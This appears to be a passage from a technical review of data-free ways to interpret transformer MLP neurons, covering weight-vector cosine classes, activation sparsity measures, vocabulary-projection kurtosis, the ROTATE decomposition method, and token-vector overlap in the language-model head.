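The angles between a gated neuron's three weight vectors can still be computed without data. In an ungated model, a neuron adds more of the direction it detects if the cosine between $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ is near 1, and removes some of it if the cosine is near −1. If the cosine is near zero, the neuron writes in a different direction.

A gated neuron has two input vectors, so Gerstner and Schütze use both $\cos(w_{\mathrm{in}}, w_{\mathrm{out}})$ and $|\cos(w_{\mathrm{gate}}, w_{\mathrm{out}})|$. The sign of the second doesn't matter because flipping the signs of $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ together leaves the neuron unchanged. They count a cosine as clearly different from zero if its size exceeds 0.5, which gives six classes:

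| Class | $\cos(w_{\mathrm{in}}, w_{\mathrm{out}})$ | $\lvert\cos(w_{\mathrm{gate}}, w_{\mathrm{out}})\rvert$ | Share of OLMo-7B neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 6.8% |
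| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 54.6% |

For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might strengthen an existing prediction of "review" only when the gate detects that a verb should come next. The third cosine, $\cos(w_{\mathrm{gate}}, w_{\mathrm{in}})$, doesn't affect the class. Gerstner and Schütze use it only to mark some members of a class as atypical, such as an enrichment neuron whose two input vectors are orthogonal. The shares in the table include these atypical members.

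The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, but chance can't explain these numbers, because the cosine between two random vectors in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of only about 0.016. However, at a cosine of 0.5, three quarters of the output vector's squared length is orthogonal to the input vector. The cosines rarely come close to ±1, and Gurnee and colleagues found a similar limit of about ±0.8 in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. Enrichment neurons therefore mostly add something related to what they detect, as when a neuron that detects Ireland writes "Dublin".

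The two input vectors are nearly orthogonal in most neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports the same for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Orthogonal vectors can still help detect the same concept. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each have a cosine of 0.71 with $(1, 1)$, so a neuron that requires the input to have a positive dot product with both vectors detects $(1, 1)$ more precisely than either vector could alone. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking.

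Large activations usually occur when the gate is open, and the linear reading is then positive about as often as it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two detectors, one for inputs along $w_{\mathrm{gate}} + w_{\mathrm{in}}$, which produce large positive activations, and one for inputs along $w_{\mathrm{gate}} - w_{\mathrm{in}}$, which produce large negative activations.

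Suppose a neuron's two input vectors are orthogonal and equally long. In a conditional enrichment neuron with $\cos(w_{\mathrm{in}}, w_{\mathrm{out}}) = c$ and a gate orthogonal to the output, each of the two detectors adds a vector that has a cosine of $c/\sqrt2$ with the direction it detects. If the gate is instead aligned with the output, as in a proportional change neuron, one detector strengthens the direction it detects and the other weakens its own.

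### The same pattern in twelve models

Gerstner and Schütze computed these cosines for 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In every model, the median of $\cos(w_{\mathrm{in}}, w_{\mathrm{out}})$ is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons and up to 50% of those in layers 7 to 11 write to a direction they also read. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. The last layers have relatively few neurons that write to a direction they read, and many of those are depletion or proportional change neurons. The remaining neurons in the model do not cluster around zero on both cosines, which suggests that many weakly strengthen or weaken what they read.

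The order is roughly the reverse of the one in GPT-2, where neurons that oppose their own input are mostly in the early layers. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early-middle layers add related information to concepts, while the last layers remove information that isn't needed for the next prediction. They have not yet tested this by ablating neurons.

These cosines describe what a neuron does to a direction in the stream, not how often the direction is present or whether the neuron responds to anything else. The only direct evidence linking $\cos(w_{\mathrm{in}}, w_{\mathrm{out}})$ to activation frequency comes from ungated models, in which neurons that are nearly always on tend to oppose their input. Gerstner and Schütze did not measure activation frequency by class, and no later study seems to have done so.

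### How many meanings a gated neuron has

The cosines are also poorly tested as a predictor of polysemanticity. Gerstner and Schütze examined one neuron from each class in detail, but they chose neurons in the last layers of OLMo-7B that they expected to be easy to interpret. They say their interpretations may not apply to polysemantic neurons.

Whether a neuron looks monosemantic or polysemantic also depends on which of its activations one counts, even though its weights stay the same. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten text excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which unit a further excerpt belonged to. When the excerpts came from the strongest activations, the model did about as well with neurons in Gemma 3 4B as with the features of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using a larger set of rarely active features.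 When the excerpts came from the whole range of activations, it did noticeably worse with the neurons.

They also found that more than half of the feature activations in late layers came from transcoder features that closely matched a single neuron. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, the share was close to zero. One explanation they offer is that early neurons are more polysemantic, but a transcoder's initialisation and training also affect how many of its features match early neurons.

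A test on two-word phrases supports the same conclusion. It used 1,500 phrases and, for each one, the neuron in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected it. The neuron's strongest example in ordinary text never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the strongest example contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases. This fits the earlier finding that neurons in Pythia's early layers detect phrases jointly.

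Layers with a negative median $\cos(w_{\mathrm{in}}, w_{\mathrm{out}})$ tend to have neurons that are easier to match to single features. But many other things also change with depth, so this is only weak evidence about whether the cosine could identify monosemantic neurons within a layer. The cosine between the two input vectors is an even less promising explanation, because it is near zero in almost every layer.

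### Measuring sparsity without zeros

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, define sparsity by how many activations can be set to zero with little loss of accuracy. For each token, they keep the largest activations until their absolute values add up to a fraction $p$ of the total, and set the rest to zero. If six activations have sizes 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then $p = 0.8$ keeps the first two, for a sparsity of 67%. They lower $p$ until the model's average accuracy on nine tasks falls to 99% of its original value, and call the sparsity at that point the critical sparsity.

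They applied the rule both to the full activations $a$ and to the gate values $\sigma(w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x)$ alone:

| Pretrained models | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Critical sparsity of $a$ | Critical sparsity of gate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 50, 59, 69, 74% | 23, 29, 42, 53% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1, 3, 8 | 44, 50, 52% | 27, 26, 28% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 47, 50, 71, 61, 72, 66% | 17, 26, 40, 37, 48, 40% |

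Larger models usually tolerate more sparsity, although Qwen2.5 does not follow the trend consistently. At 74% sparsity, Gemma 3 27B keeps an average of 26% of its neurons on each token, so the average neuron is kept on 26% of tokens. The sparsity figure alone doesn't show how much this share varies between neurons.

Even a vector of independent Gaussian numbers looks fairly sparse by this rule, which removes 35% of its entries with $p = 0.9$ and about 50% with $p = 0.8$. A critical sparsity of 50% is therefore weak evidence that neurons detect rare features. The product of two independent Gaussian numbers has heavier tails, with a kurtosis of 9 instead of 3, so the multiplication in a gated neuron may explain part of the gap between the two right-hand columns.

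For a fixed $p$, Szatkowski and colleagues found similar sparsity across most layers of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, apart from some early layers and a few outliers. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over many steps, the first and last layers were the sparsest.

Apart from exceptions such as Laguna-XS.2, gated models have so few dead neurons that there is even less variation to predict. Singh and Sajjad found almost none in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and in two Qwen2.5 models the share of dead neurons rounds to 0.00% in every layer they tested. But they count a neuron as alive if its gate value leaves a narrow range around zero even once, so many of the live neurons could still matter on only a few tokens.

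### Training gated neurons to be silent

With a ReLU gate, a neuron's activation can again be exactly zero. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained gated models with ReLU and added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the average absolute activation. The penalty discourages activations that don't improve the model's predictions.

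The 1.5-billion-parameter model from Cetin and colleagues has 5,632 neurons per layer and no MLP biases. The isotropic formula predicts that half of these neurons, 2,816, are active on a typical token, with or without the penalty. Without it, an average of 911 (16%) were active. With the penalty they recommend, the average was below 30 (about 0.5%), so the formula overestimates the number by a factor of nearly 100. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.4% without the penalty and 46.2% with it.

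If all the gate readings had the same Gaussian distribution, their mean would have to be about 1 standard deviation below zero in the first model and 2.6 in the second. A coupling between $w_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and the mean input could produce this shift, as it does in Phi-2, but Cetin and colleagues did not measure that coupling. Neurons that respond only to specific features would also fire rarely, but their readings would not be Gaussian.

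Larger models became sparser under the same penalty, averaging 39 active neurons per layer at 0.5 billion parameters and 24 at 2 billion. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first two layers were the least active, and activity peaked in the early-middle layers. Some tokens activated over ten times as many neurons as the layer's average. Activity was lowest on predictable fragments such as "doi" and "nlm" in web links and highest on informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". A single number computed from a layer's weights can't capture this variation between tokens.

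The penalty also makes norms harder to use as predictors. Shrinking $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ and enlarging $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ by the same factor lowers the penalty without changing what the neuron does or how often it fires. Weight decay limits this rescaling, but a model trained with the penalty may still have a different balance of norms from one trained without it, for reasons unrelated to firing.

### Candidates that remain untested

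None of these studies shows that a data-free statistic predicts activation sparsity in gated models. Szatkowski and colleagues found no clear relationship between critical sparsity and the number or width of a model's layers. They recommend "data-free" sparsification, meaning rules that need no calibration on a separate dataset, but their own rule still depends on the value of each activation. Architecture alone cannot predict critical sparsity, because instruction tuning raised it from 74% to 84% in Gemma 3 27B without changing the architecture.

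The early-middle layers have the highest $\cos(w_{\mathrm{in}}, w_{\mathrm{out}})$ in Gerstner and Schütze's models, and activity also peaks there in the L1-trained model. If the relationship holds within a single model, a higher median cosine would predict a more active layer. Within a layer, the relationship might well have the opposite sign, because very frequent firing goes with a negative cosine for individual neurons in GPT-2.

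The norm of $w_{\mathrm{gate}}$ might also predict how often a neuron fires. In Phi-2, neurons with larger input norms fired less often, and the same could be true of gates. The weight calculations for testing either idea would be quick, since Gerstner and Schütze needed less than a minute per model to compute all the cosines on one graphics card. Measuring activations would take longer and require choosing between counting open gates and counting large activations, which could give different rankings of the same neurons.

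## Projecting weights onto the vocabulary: kurtosis as a sign of a single meaning

Projecting a neuron's weights onto the unembedding gives a score for each token. Unlike biases, norms and cosines, these scores give some idea of which words the neuron deals with, and their distribution may indicate whether the neuron has one meaning or several.

### A score for every token

Let $U$ be the unembedding, with one column per token. The vocabulary projection of a weight vector $w$ is

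$$z = wU$$

If $w$ is an output vector, $z_i$ approximates how much the neuron raises the score of token $i$ per unit of activation. The approximation ignores the final normalisation and the effect of later layers on the neuron's output. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes the logit lens as applying the same matrix to a model's hidden states to show how its predictions develop from layer to layer. A vocabulary projection needs no input because it applies the matrix to weights.

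Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, give an example from Llama-2-7B. The top tokens of one output vector include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand", so the neuron appears to promote Harry Potter. Such a neuron should have a few large scores and many close to zero, and therefore a high kurtosis. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens whose scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the kurtosis is

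$$\mathrm{kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\left(\frac{z_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

The fourth power makes vocabulary kurtosis very sensitive to outliers. Multiplying $w$ by a constant doesn't change the kurtosis, so it avoids the scaling problem that affects norms. Kurtosis treats positive and negative outliers alike, but skewness, which uses the third power, distinguishes neurons that promote a few tokens from neurons that suppress a few.

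Suppose a neuron gives a score of 10 to each of 50 related tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000, and the other scores are Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The 50 tokens contribute 0.001 × 10⁴ = 10 to the average fourth power, compared with 3 from all the others. The variance rises only to 1.1, so the kurtosis is about 13/1.1² ≈ 10.7.

Now add up $k$ such vectors for unrelated concepts, each with kurtosis $K$. If their scores are independent, the sum has $k$ times the variance and $k$ times the excess fourth moment (the part above the Gaussian value). Dividing by the squared variance gives

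$$\mathrm{kurt} = 3 + \frac{K-3}{k}$$

so the kurtosis approaches the Gaussian value of 3 as the number of concepts grows.

| What the neuron promotes | Vocabulary kurtosis |
|---|---|
| One concept, 50 tokens with a score of 10 | 10.7 |
| Sum of two such concepts | 6.9 |
| Sum of ten | 3.8 |
| Sum of fifty | 3.2 |
| One concept, 50 tokens with a score of 5 | 3.5 |
| A single token with a score of 30 | 18.5 |

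Kurtosis depends on how strongly a neuron promotes concepts as well as how many it promotes, so a neuron that promotes one concept weakly has a lower kurtosis than the sum of ten strong ones. Kurtosis is highest when a single token has an extreme score, which could be a quirk of that token's vector. Gurnee and colleagues reduced this problem in their GPT-2 study by using the cosine between the output vector and each token's vector, so that tokens with unusually long vectors don't get larger scores.

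### Which neurons have high kurtosis

Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with high kurtosis become more common after about the middle layer of GPT-2-medium. Most of them promote a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Near the final layer, the balance shifts suddenly towards neurons that suppress such a set, for example tokens containing an opening bracket. The pattern was almost the same in all five of their GPT-2-medium models, and five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results.

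The suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they respond when such a token is plausible but not certain. We could not have learned this from the output vector's projection alone.

Avrahamy and colleagues proposed that high vocabulary kurtosis is a sign of a monosemantic neuron, and tested this on neurons that Hong and colleagues had already linked to single concepts. Hong and colleagues started with the 352,256 neurons in each of Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. They dropped 30% of each layer's output vectors based on their average score, asked GPT-4 how clearly the top tokens of the rest expressed a concept, and checked the best candidates themselves. They then added noise to one vector at a time and kept the vector only if this substantially changed the model's answers about its concept but not about others.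 This left 105 neurons in Llama-2-7B and 180 in OLMo-7B.

The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly sampled neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. The comparison is partly circular, because Hong and colleagues found the concept neurons by reading the same vocabulary projections. A neuron's top tokens are more likely to look coherent if they stand out from the noise, which also raises the kurtosis. The noise test provides independent evidence that the neurons matter for their concepts, but it covers only neurons already selected by that reading.

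We also can't infer from this result how many high-kurtosis neurons have a single meaning. The 105 concept neurons in Llama-2-7B come from layers 12 to 27, which contain about 176,000 neurons. Half of the 105 are in the top tenth by kurtosis, along with some 17,500 other neurons. Many of those others may also have a single meaning, since Hong and colleagues were not trying to find every concept neuron, but the comparison provides no evidence either way.

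Avrahamy and colleagues also tracked kurtosis during the training of OLMo-2-7B. The median started near the Gaussian value, rose sharply early on, and ended highest in layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers. Training evidently produces the heavy tails, but this doesn't show that they come from single meanings.

### ROTATE

If a neuron's weight vector is a sum of several concept directions, the sum may have low kurtosis even though each direction has high kurtosis. ROTATE, the method that Avrahamy and colleagues developed, tries to recover those directions. It searches for a vector $v$ that is close to $w$ but has a sharper vocabulary projection, and calls it a vocabulary channel. Each search minimises

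$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda\log\bigl(1+\kappa(vU)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis minus 3. The first term rewards high kurtosis, the second penalises moving away from $w$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

ROTATE obtains $v$ by multiplying $w$ by a Householder matrix:

$$R = I - \frac{2hh^{T}}{\|h\|^2}$$

Despite the method's name, this matrix $R$ is a reflection, not a rotation. It leaves the length of $w$ unchanged. The search adjusts only the vector $h$, but that is enough to turn $w$ into any vector $v$ of the same length, by setting $h = w - v$. For example, $h = (-2, 4)$ sends $w = (3, 4)$ to $v = (5, 0)$. This explains why Avrahamy and colleagues got virtually identical results when they combined two reflections into a true rotation.

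After finding a channel, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, so that the next search has to find different ones. Without masking, 20 searches kept returning to nearly the same direction and accounted for only 19% of the weight vector's norm, compared with 78% with it. Avrahamy and colleagues also mask "glitch tokens" from the start. These tokens have poorly trained vectors of extreme length, so the search would otherwise keep finding them, just as the single token in the table above produces the highest kurtosis.

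Because the number of searches per vector is fixed in advance, ROTATE doesn't estimate how many meanings a neuron has.

The search would find channels with high kurtosis even in pure noise, so a channel's high kurtosis is also not evidence that the neuron contains the concept. For example, if $w$ and 256,000 token vectors are random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions (the sizes in Gemma-2-2B), the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.021 and $\kappa$ is close to 0. Tilting $w$ towards one arbitrary token until that token's score is 0.6 lowers the cosine with the original vector to 0.8, but it also puts the token 29 standard deviations above the mean, which raises $\kappa$ to 2.7. With $\lambda = 0.3$, one of the values that Avrahamy and colleagues tried, the loss falls from 0 to about −0.19. The search would therefore select the tilted vector over the original, although the neuron has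 nothing to do with the token.

One of their own measurements makes this a serious concern. For 20 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, they looked up where each channel's top 50 tokens ranked in the neuron's original projection. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the 128,000 expected for tokens chosen at random. They conclude that ROTATE finds tokens that the original projection obscures. But some of these tokens may have little connection to the neuron. A mixture of strongly promoted and strongly suppressed tokens could also produce a median near the middle, so the median doesn't show whether the tokens are related to the neuron.

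### Testing the channels on text

To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues decomposed the gate vectors of 100 random neurons in each of two layers of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and the examples in a text sample that activated it most, so only the search for channels is data-free.

To test a description, a language model wrote 40 sentences that matched it and 40 that didn't. A channel counted as faithful if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others. A second test measured how completely the channels cover a neuron's behaviour. For texts that strongly activate the neuron, a language model had to pick the description of the best-aligned channel from a list that also included four descriptions from other neurons, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

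For comparison, the researchers took the 15 features of a sparse autoencoder that best matched each gate vector and obtained descriptions for them in two ways. These baselines had faithfulness scores of 0.33 to 0.49. The table shows the better of the two in each case.

| Model and layer | ROTATE faithfulness | Best SAE faithfulness | Random faithfulness | ROTATE completeness | Best SAE completeness |
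|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

ROTATE clearly does better than chance, so noise can't explain all of its channels. The activating texts used in the descriptions can't explain its scores either, because a simpler method with the same description procedure had a faithfulness of only 0.10 and a completeness of 4% on 20 Gemma neurons. That method repeatedly takes the top 50 tokens of the original projection and masks them. But more than half of ROTATE's channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The comparison with sparse autoencoders also somewhat favors ROTATE, because the autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose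 neurons.

Avrahamy and colleagues then removed individual channels from the gate vector. Removing the channel best aligned with a text moved the neuron's activation on that text towards zero, while removing another channel left it almost unchanged. The drop is partly expected from the test's design, because removing a channel $v$ of length 1 lowers the gate reading by $(w\cdot v)(v\cdot x)$, and the researchers had assigned each text to the channel with the largest $v\cdot x$. The small effect of the other channels is more informative, because it suggests that different channels respond to different texts.

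For output vectors, they inserted the weight vector into the model in place of a token's representation and had the model generate text from it. Removing a channel made its top tokens 87 to 90% less frequent in the generated text. Removing a different channel from the same neuron made them 14 to 24% more frequent on average, though the change varied greatly between cases.

One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B shows how the channels can add information to a list of top tokens. It has large positive activations on code and formal text about negative numbers, and large negative ones on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". One gate channel detects "negative" and another detects "until". Among the output channels, one promotes "negative" and "positive" when the activation is positive, and others promote "wasn't", "until" and "waiting" when it is negative. The neuron therefore has at least two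 functions, depending on the sign of its activation, as we might expect of a gated neuron.

In Llama, faithfulness was lower in the early layers (0.50 in layer 4 and 0.49 in layer 8) than in layer 18 (0.71), and completeness was lower too. In Gemma, faithfulness hardly changed with depth, going from 0.47 in layer 2 to 0.43 in layer 24. The models probably differ because Gemma uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so if an early neuron detects an input token, its gate vector will also line up with that token in the unembedding. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices, so the same neuron might show no pattern when projected onto the unembedding.

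The channels were most useful for describing moderately strong activations. Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channel descriptions within each of 150 Llama neurons and compared them with descriptions based on the inputs that activate each neuron most. On inputs ranked 100 to 500 by activation, the ROTATE descriptions beat those of the strongest activation-based method in 63 to 69% of comparisons judged by a language model. On the top 100 inputs, ROTATE nearly tied with another method that combines activating inputs and vocabulary projections. The advantage on weaker activations matters when judging whether a neuron has one meaning.

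### Reading the weights of learned dictionaries

Researchers have also used vocabulary projections to interpret the features of sparse autoencoders. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) projected decoder vectors onto the unembedding and encoder vectors onto the embedding. They called a feature semantic if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on a few of its top 100 tokens.

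By this definition, 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B directly promote a coherent set of output tokens. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs, each of which Liu and Deng set at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model. About 50% of features qualified when they used the 25th percentile instead, and about 10% when they used the 75th. The order of the layers changed much less.

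In the Gemma models, the share of semantic features is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. Llama-3.1-8B does not show this U-shape. Almost none of its early features promote a coherent set of output tokens, while over half of those in the last layer do. The share that recognise a coherent set of input tokens starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model. The U-shape in Gemma therefore probably combines early features that recognise tokens with late features that predict them, because the input and output embeddings share a matrix, which makes both kinds visible in the same projection.

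Liu and Deng checked their labels against Llama-3-70B-Instruct's judgements of which token lists had a single coherent meaning. The two largely matched, but the model was given only the tokens, so this check doesn't test how the features behave. They also removed features while the model under study was processing text. Removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a non-semantic feature of similar size. This difference is expected in late layers, where the projection almost directly calculates the effect of removal. It is more impressive in layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, where the medians were 1.36 and 0.04 even though many later layers could have altered the signal.

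*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces WeightLens, a method for describing transcoder features. WeightLens projects each feature's encoder vector onto the embedding and keeps tokens whose scores are more than 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, depending on the model. It also collects tokens from earlier features with unusually strong connections to the feature. Finally, it runs the model on the candidate tokens and discards those that don't activate the feature.

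If scores followed a Gaussian distribution, a threshold of 4.5 standard deviations would still let through an average of 0.9 tokens per feature with Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000. Many features would therefore have a candidate token by chance alone, which is why this last step is necessary. The check needs no body of text, but it needs forward passes, so WeightLens is not entirely data-free.

WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2-small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the Gemma and Llama models, the share fell in the middle layers, where many features depend on context. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the descriptions with activation-based ones for about 250 features per layer. The WeightLens descriptions usually scored at least as well on whether matching text activates the feature. They scored worse on purity, which measures whether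 the feature stays inactive on other text. Purity is the more relevant measure for judging whether a feature has one meaning, because a correct list of triggers may leave others out.

These studies do not show that weights alone reveal the features of a language model. Liu and Deng, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues, analysed dictionaries that other researchers had trained on large numbers of activations. That training had already largely separated the meanings, whereas ROTATE has to separate them using a neuron's weights.

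### One meaning that no set of tokens expresses

A neuron with low vocabulary kurtosis may have many meanings, or it may have one that doesn't correspond to a small set of tokens. Some single meanings cover too much of the vocabulary. If a neuron gives the same positive score to a fraction $f$ of all tokens and zero to the rest, its kurtosis is

$$\frac{1}{f(1-f)} - 3$$

The kurtosis is 998 if the class contains 0.1% of tokens, but only 3, the same as for Gaussian noise, if it contains 21%, and 1 if it contains half the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with a broad class like this in GPT-2-medium, which promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't. Its function is clear, but a search for high kurtosis would miss it.

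Other neurons don't act on particular tokens. The neuron in GPT-2-medium that adjusts the model's confidence through the final LayerNorm has token scores that vary less than those of any other neuron in the model. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that control attention, including one in layer 4 that makes an attention head in layer 5 attend to the beginning-of-text token. That token contributes almost nothing to the head's output, so the neuron reduces the head's effect. Among the autoencoder features that Liu and Deng studied in Gemma, those without a clear set of tokens tended to align more strongly with the next layer's attention weights. Many of them may help route information instead of predicting words.

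Projecting onto the wrong matrix can hide a feature's meaning, most clearly in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Many autoencoder features in those layers respond to a coherent set of input tokens, but hardly any show a pattern in the unembedding. Low kurtosis in the output projection of an early layer is therefore weak evidence of polysemanticity, especially in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. The tuned lens, an extension of the logit lens, might help because it learns a correction for each layer, but this requires activations.

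High kurtosis can wrongly suggest that a neuron has a single meaning, because a neuron whose output has one meaning may still respond to unrelated phrases. For example, a neuron that promotes only "York" might fire after both "New" and "Duke of". In *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026), a language model sorted the top-token lists of 1,152 selected MLP neurons into classes such as parts of words and subject vocabulary, but could not place 36% of them in any class. To find out what activates two of the neurons, the researchers ran the model containing them on 10 million tokens of text. One responded to words from microbiology and biochemistry, and the other to the first pieces of long words.

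Vocabulary kurtosis is probably most useful for comparing neurons within a late layer, where output vectors affect the token scores most directly. Even there, it still needs a direct test, such as choosing neurons at random, counting the unrelated triggers of each in a large sample of text, and checking whether those with higher kurtosis have fewer. Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on random neurons, but they measured how well its channels matched the neurons' activations, not whether kurtosis predicts the number of meanings.

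## Overlap between token vectors in the language-model head

Vocabulary projections compare a neuron with the token vectors in the unembedding. We can also compare the token vectors with one another.

### The measurement

With tokens as the features, Liu and colleagues scale every row of the language-model head to length 1 and average the squared cosines over all pairs of rows. For $V$ tokens with unit vectors $\hat w_i$, the mean squared overlap is

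$$\overline{c^2} = \frac{2}{V(V-1)}\sum_{i<j}(\hat w_i\cdot\hat w_j)^2$$

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and therefore 1.26 billion pairs, but summing their squared overlaps doesn't require computing each one. If $\hat W$ is the matrix of token vectors scaled to unit length, one per row, the squared entries of $\hat W\hat W^T$ and $\hat W^T\hat W$ have the same sum, and the second matrix is only 768 by 768 in the smallest GPT-2. Subtracting the number of tokens, $V$, from this sum removes each token's overlap with itself.

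Liu and colleagues applied this to models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the width of the residual stream. They concluded that these models are in strong superposition, like the toy networks that stored every feature and let the vectors overlap.

### What chance alone would give

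The squared cosine between vectors with random directions in $m$ dimensions also averages $1/m$. A unit vector's squared cosines with $m$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, and if the vector's direction is random, they all have the same average.

The average can't go much lower than that, either. The eigenvalues of $\hat W^T\hat W$ add up to $V$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when all $m$ of them equal $V/m$. This gives the version of the Welch bound that applies to averages:

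$$\overline{c^2} \ge \frac{V-m}{m(V-1)}$$

The values below come from these two formulas and the models' published sizes, not from measurements by Liu and colleagues.

| Model | Vocabulary $V$ | Width $m$ | Random vectors | Lowest possible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 50,257 | 768 | 0.001302 | 0.001282 | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 1,600 | 0.000625 | 0.000605 | 3.2% |
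| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 896 | 0.001116 | 0.001109 | 0.6% |
| OPT-66B | 50,272 | 9,216 | 0.000109 | 0.000089 | 18% |

For most of these models, the average overlap is nearly the same for the best possible packing as for random vectors. Even a small regularity in the vectors can outweigh a difference of 1.5%. Sampling noise is too small to matter, since the average over 1.26 billion random pairs would vary by only about 0.00000005.

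A head can have a low mean squared overlap and still give many different tokens identical scores. Suppose a head of width 768 divided GPT-2's vocabulary into 768 groups of about 65 tokens, gave every token in a group the same vector, and made the vectors of different groups perpendicular. It would always give "cat" the same score as about 64 other tokens, yet its mean squared overlap would be 0.001282, the lowest possible.

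The spread of the cosines is much more informative than their mean square. An equiangular tight frame is a set of vectors that reaches the Welch bound and in which every pair has a cosine of the same size. If one exists for GPT-2's dimensions, every cosine in it is 0.036 or −0.036. The largest cosine would be about 0.22 among random vectors, and it is 1 in the head with 768 groups. Liu and colleagues found that the trained vectors in their toy networks were closer to an equiangular frame than the random vectors they started from. This is better evidence that training spreads features out than a $1/m$ average would be, but it comes from networks whose features the researchers chose.

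Liu and colleagues also examined the lengths of the rows in the language models. As in the toy networks, many rows close to zero would mean that the head had dropped most tokens, so the lengths bear more directly on the conclusion than the overlaps do. However, an untrained head would pass both tests, because its random rows all have similar lengths and a mean squared overlap close to $1/m$. Showing that training has put tokens in superposition also requires evidence that the trained vectors are useful, which is why the link to the model's loss matters.

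The $1/m$ trend rules out token vectors crowding into a fixed number of directions however wide the model is, because the overlap would then stop falling with width. Even a weak common direction would raise the average overlap. If every token vector had a cosine of 0.1 with the same direction and were otherwise random, the average in 768 dimensions would be 6% above $1/m$. With a cosine of 0.2, it would be more than twice $1/m$.

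Such a common direction may have no effect on predictions. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the token scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities computed by the softmax function unchanged. Predictions can change in models that use the same matrix as their embedding, because the addition also alters the inputs. It would be safer to subtract the mean row before computing cosines, and to fold in the gains of the final normalisation, which also change the angles.

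### Correcting for dimension and chance

*Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) proposed two measures that account for dimension and chance. Graph neural networks process data made of nodes and links, such as molecules. The researchers derived feature directions from data, using either the average activations for each class or linear probes, but the formulas work for any matrix with one row per feature.

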